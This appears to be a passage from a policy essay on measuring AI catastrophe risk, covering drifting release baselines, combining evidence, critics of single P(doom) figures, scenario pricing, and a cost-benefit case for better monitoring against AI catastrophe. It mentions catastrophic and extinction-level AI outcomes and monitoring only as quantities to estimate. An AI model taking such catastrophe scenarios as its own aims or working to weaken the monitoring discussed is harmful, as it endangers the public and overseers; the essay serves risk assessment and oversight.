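Companies often judge a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, but they use different baselines. They may compare the model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. When the baseline moves with each release, risk can climb without any single release looking alarming. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6, which takes about three years at one release every 110 days. An auditor should keep the first year's baseline and report every later model against it.

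There is also no accepted way to combine test scores, usage data, incident reports and trials into one estimate. A simple average would repeat the weakness of the Baker panel's index, because good results on a well-tested pathway could hide a lack of evidence on another. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can seem more precise than it is, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. They also list harms that emerge only after other businesses have built a model into their products, and no test before release can fully anticipate these harms.

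### The case against any number

Some critics think that no number can yet represent the risk of an AI catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a figure when the real question has too many parts to keep in mind. The figures also differ. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. The institute's experts put the chance of a less extreme catastrophe, over a much longer period, at 2%.

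Sceptics also point out that AI lacks the agreed accident models and failure data that engineers have for reactors. A risk estimate produced without them could do harm, because a manager can defend a release by citing "0.47%" but not by saying "we don't know".

People who build risk models concede much of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out what rigorous quantitative modelling would require, and the result is an agenda of open questions. The modellers' best reply is that a company that releases an AI model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it has estimated that risk. Campos and colleagues argue that leaving the tolerance unstated only makes that decision harder for outsiders to examine.

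Some useful measures don't require estimating the probability of a disaster. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same done for severe AI risks. Pricing a scenario shows how bad it would be, even if nobody knows how likely it is. Another such measure is the share of planted cases that are caught.

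A single figure for catastrophe risk is too uncertain to be a condition for release, as the sceptics say, but some decisions come out the same across the whole range of estimates. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and better monitoring would cut its probability by a tenth, for $50 million a year. The monitoring is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.0005% a year, and even the dashboard's 12-month forecast of 0.01% is 20 times that. A delay that costs $10 billion a year and cuts the risk by the same fraction is worthwhile only if the chance is above 0.1% a year, so it is worthwhile on Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year but not on the dashboard's forecast.
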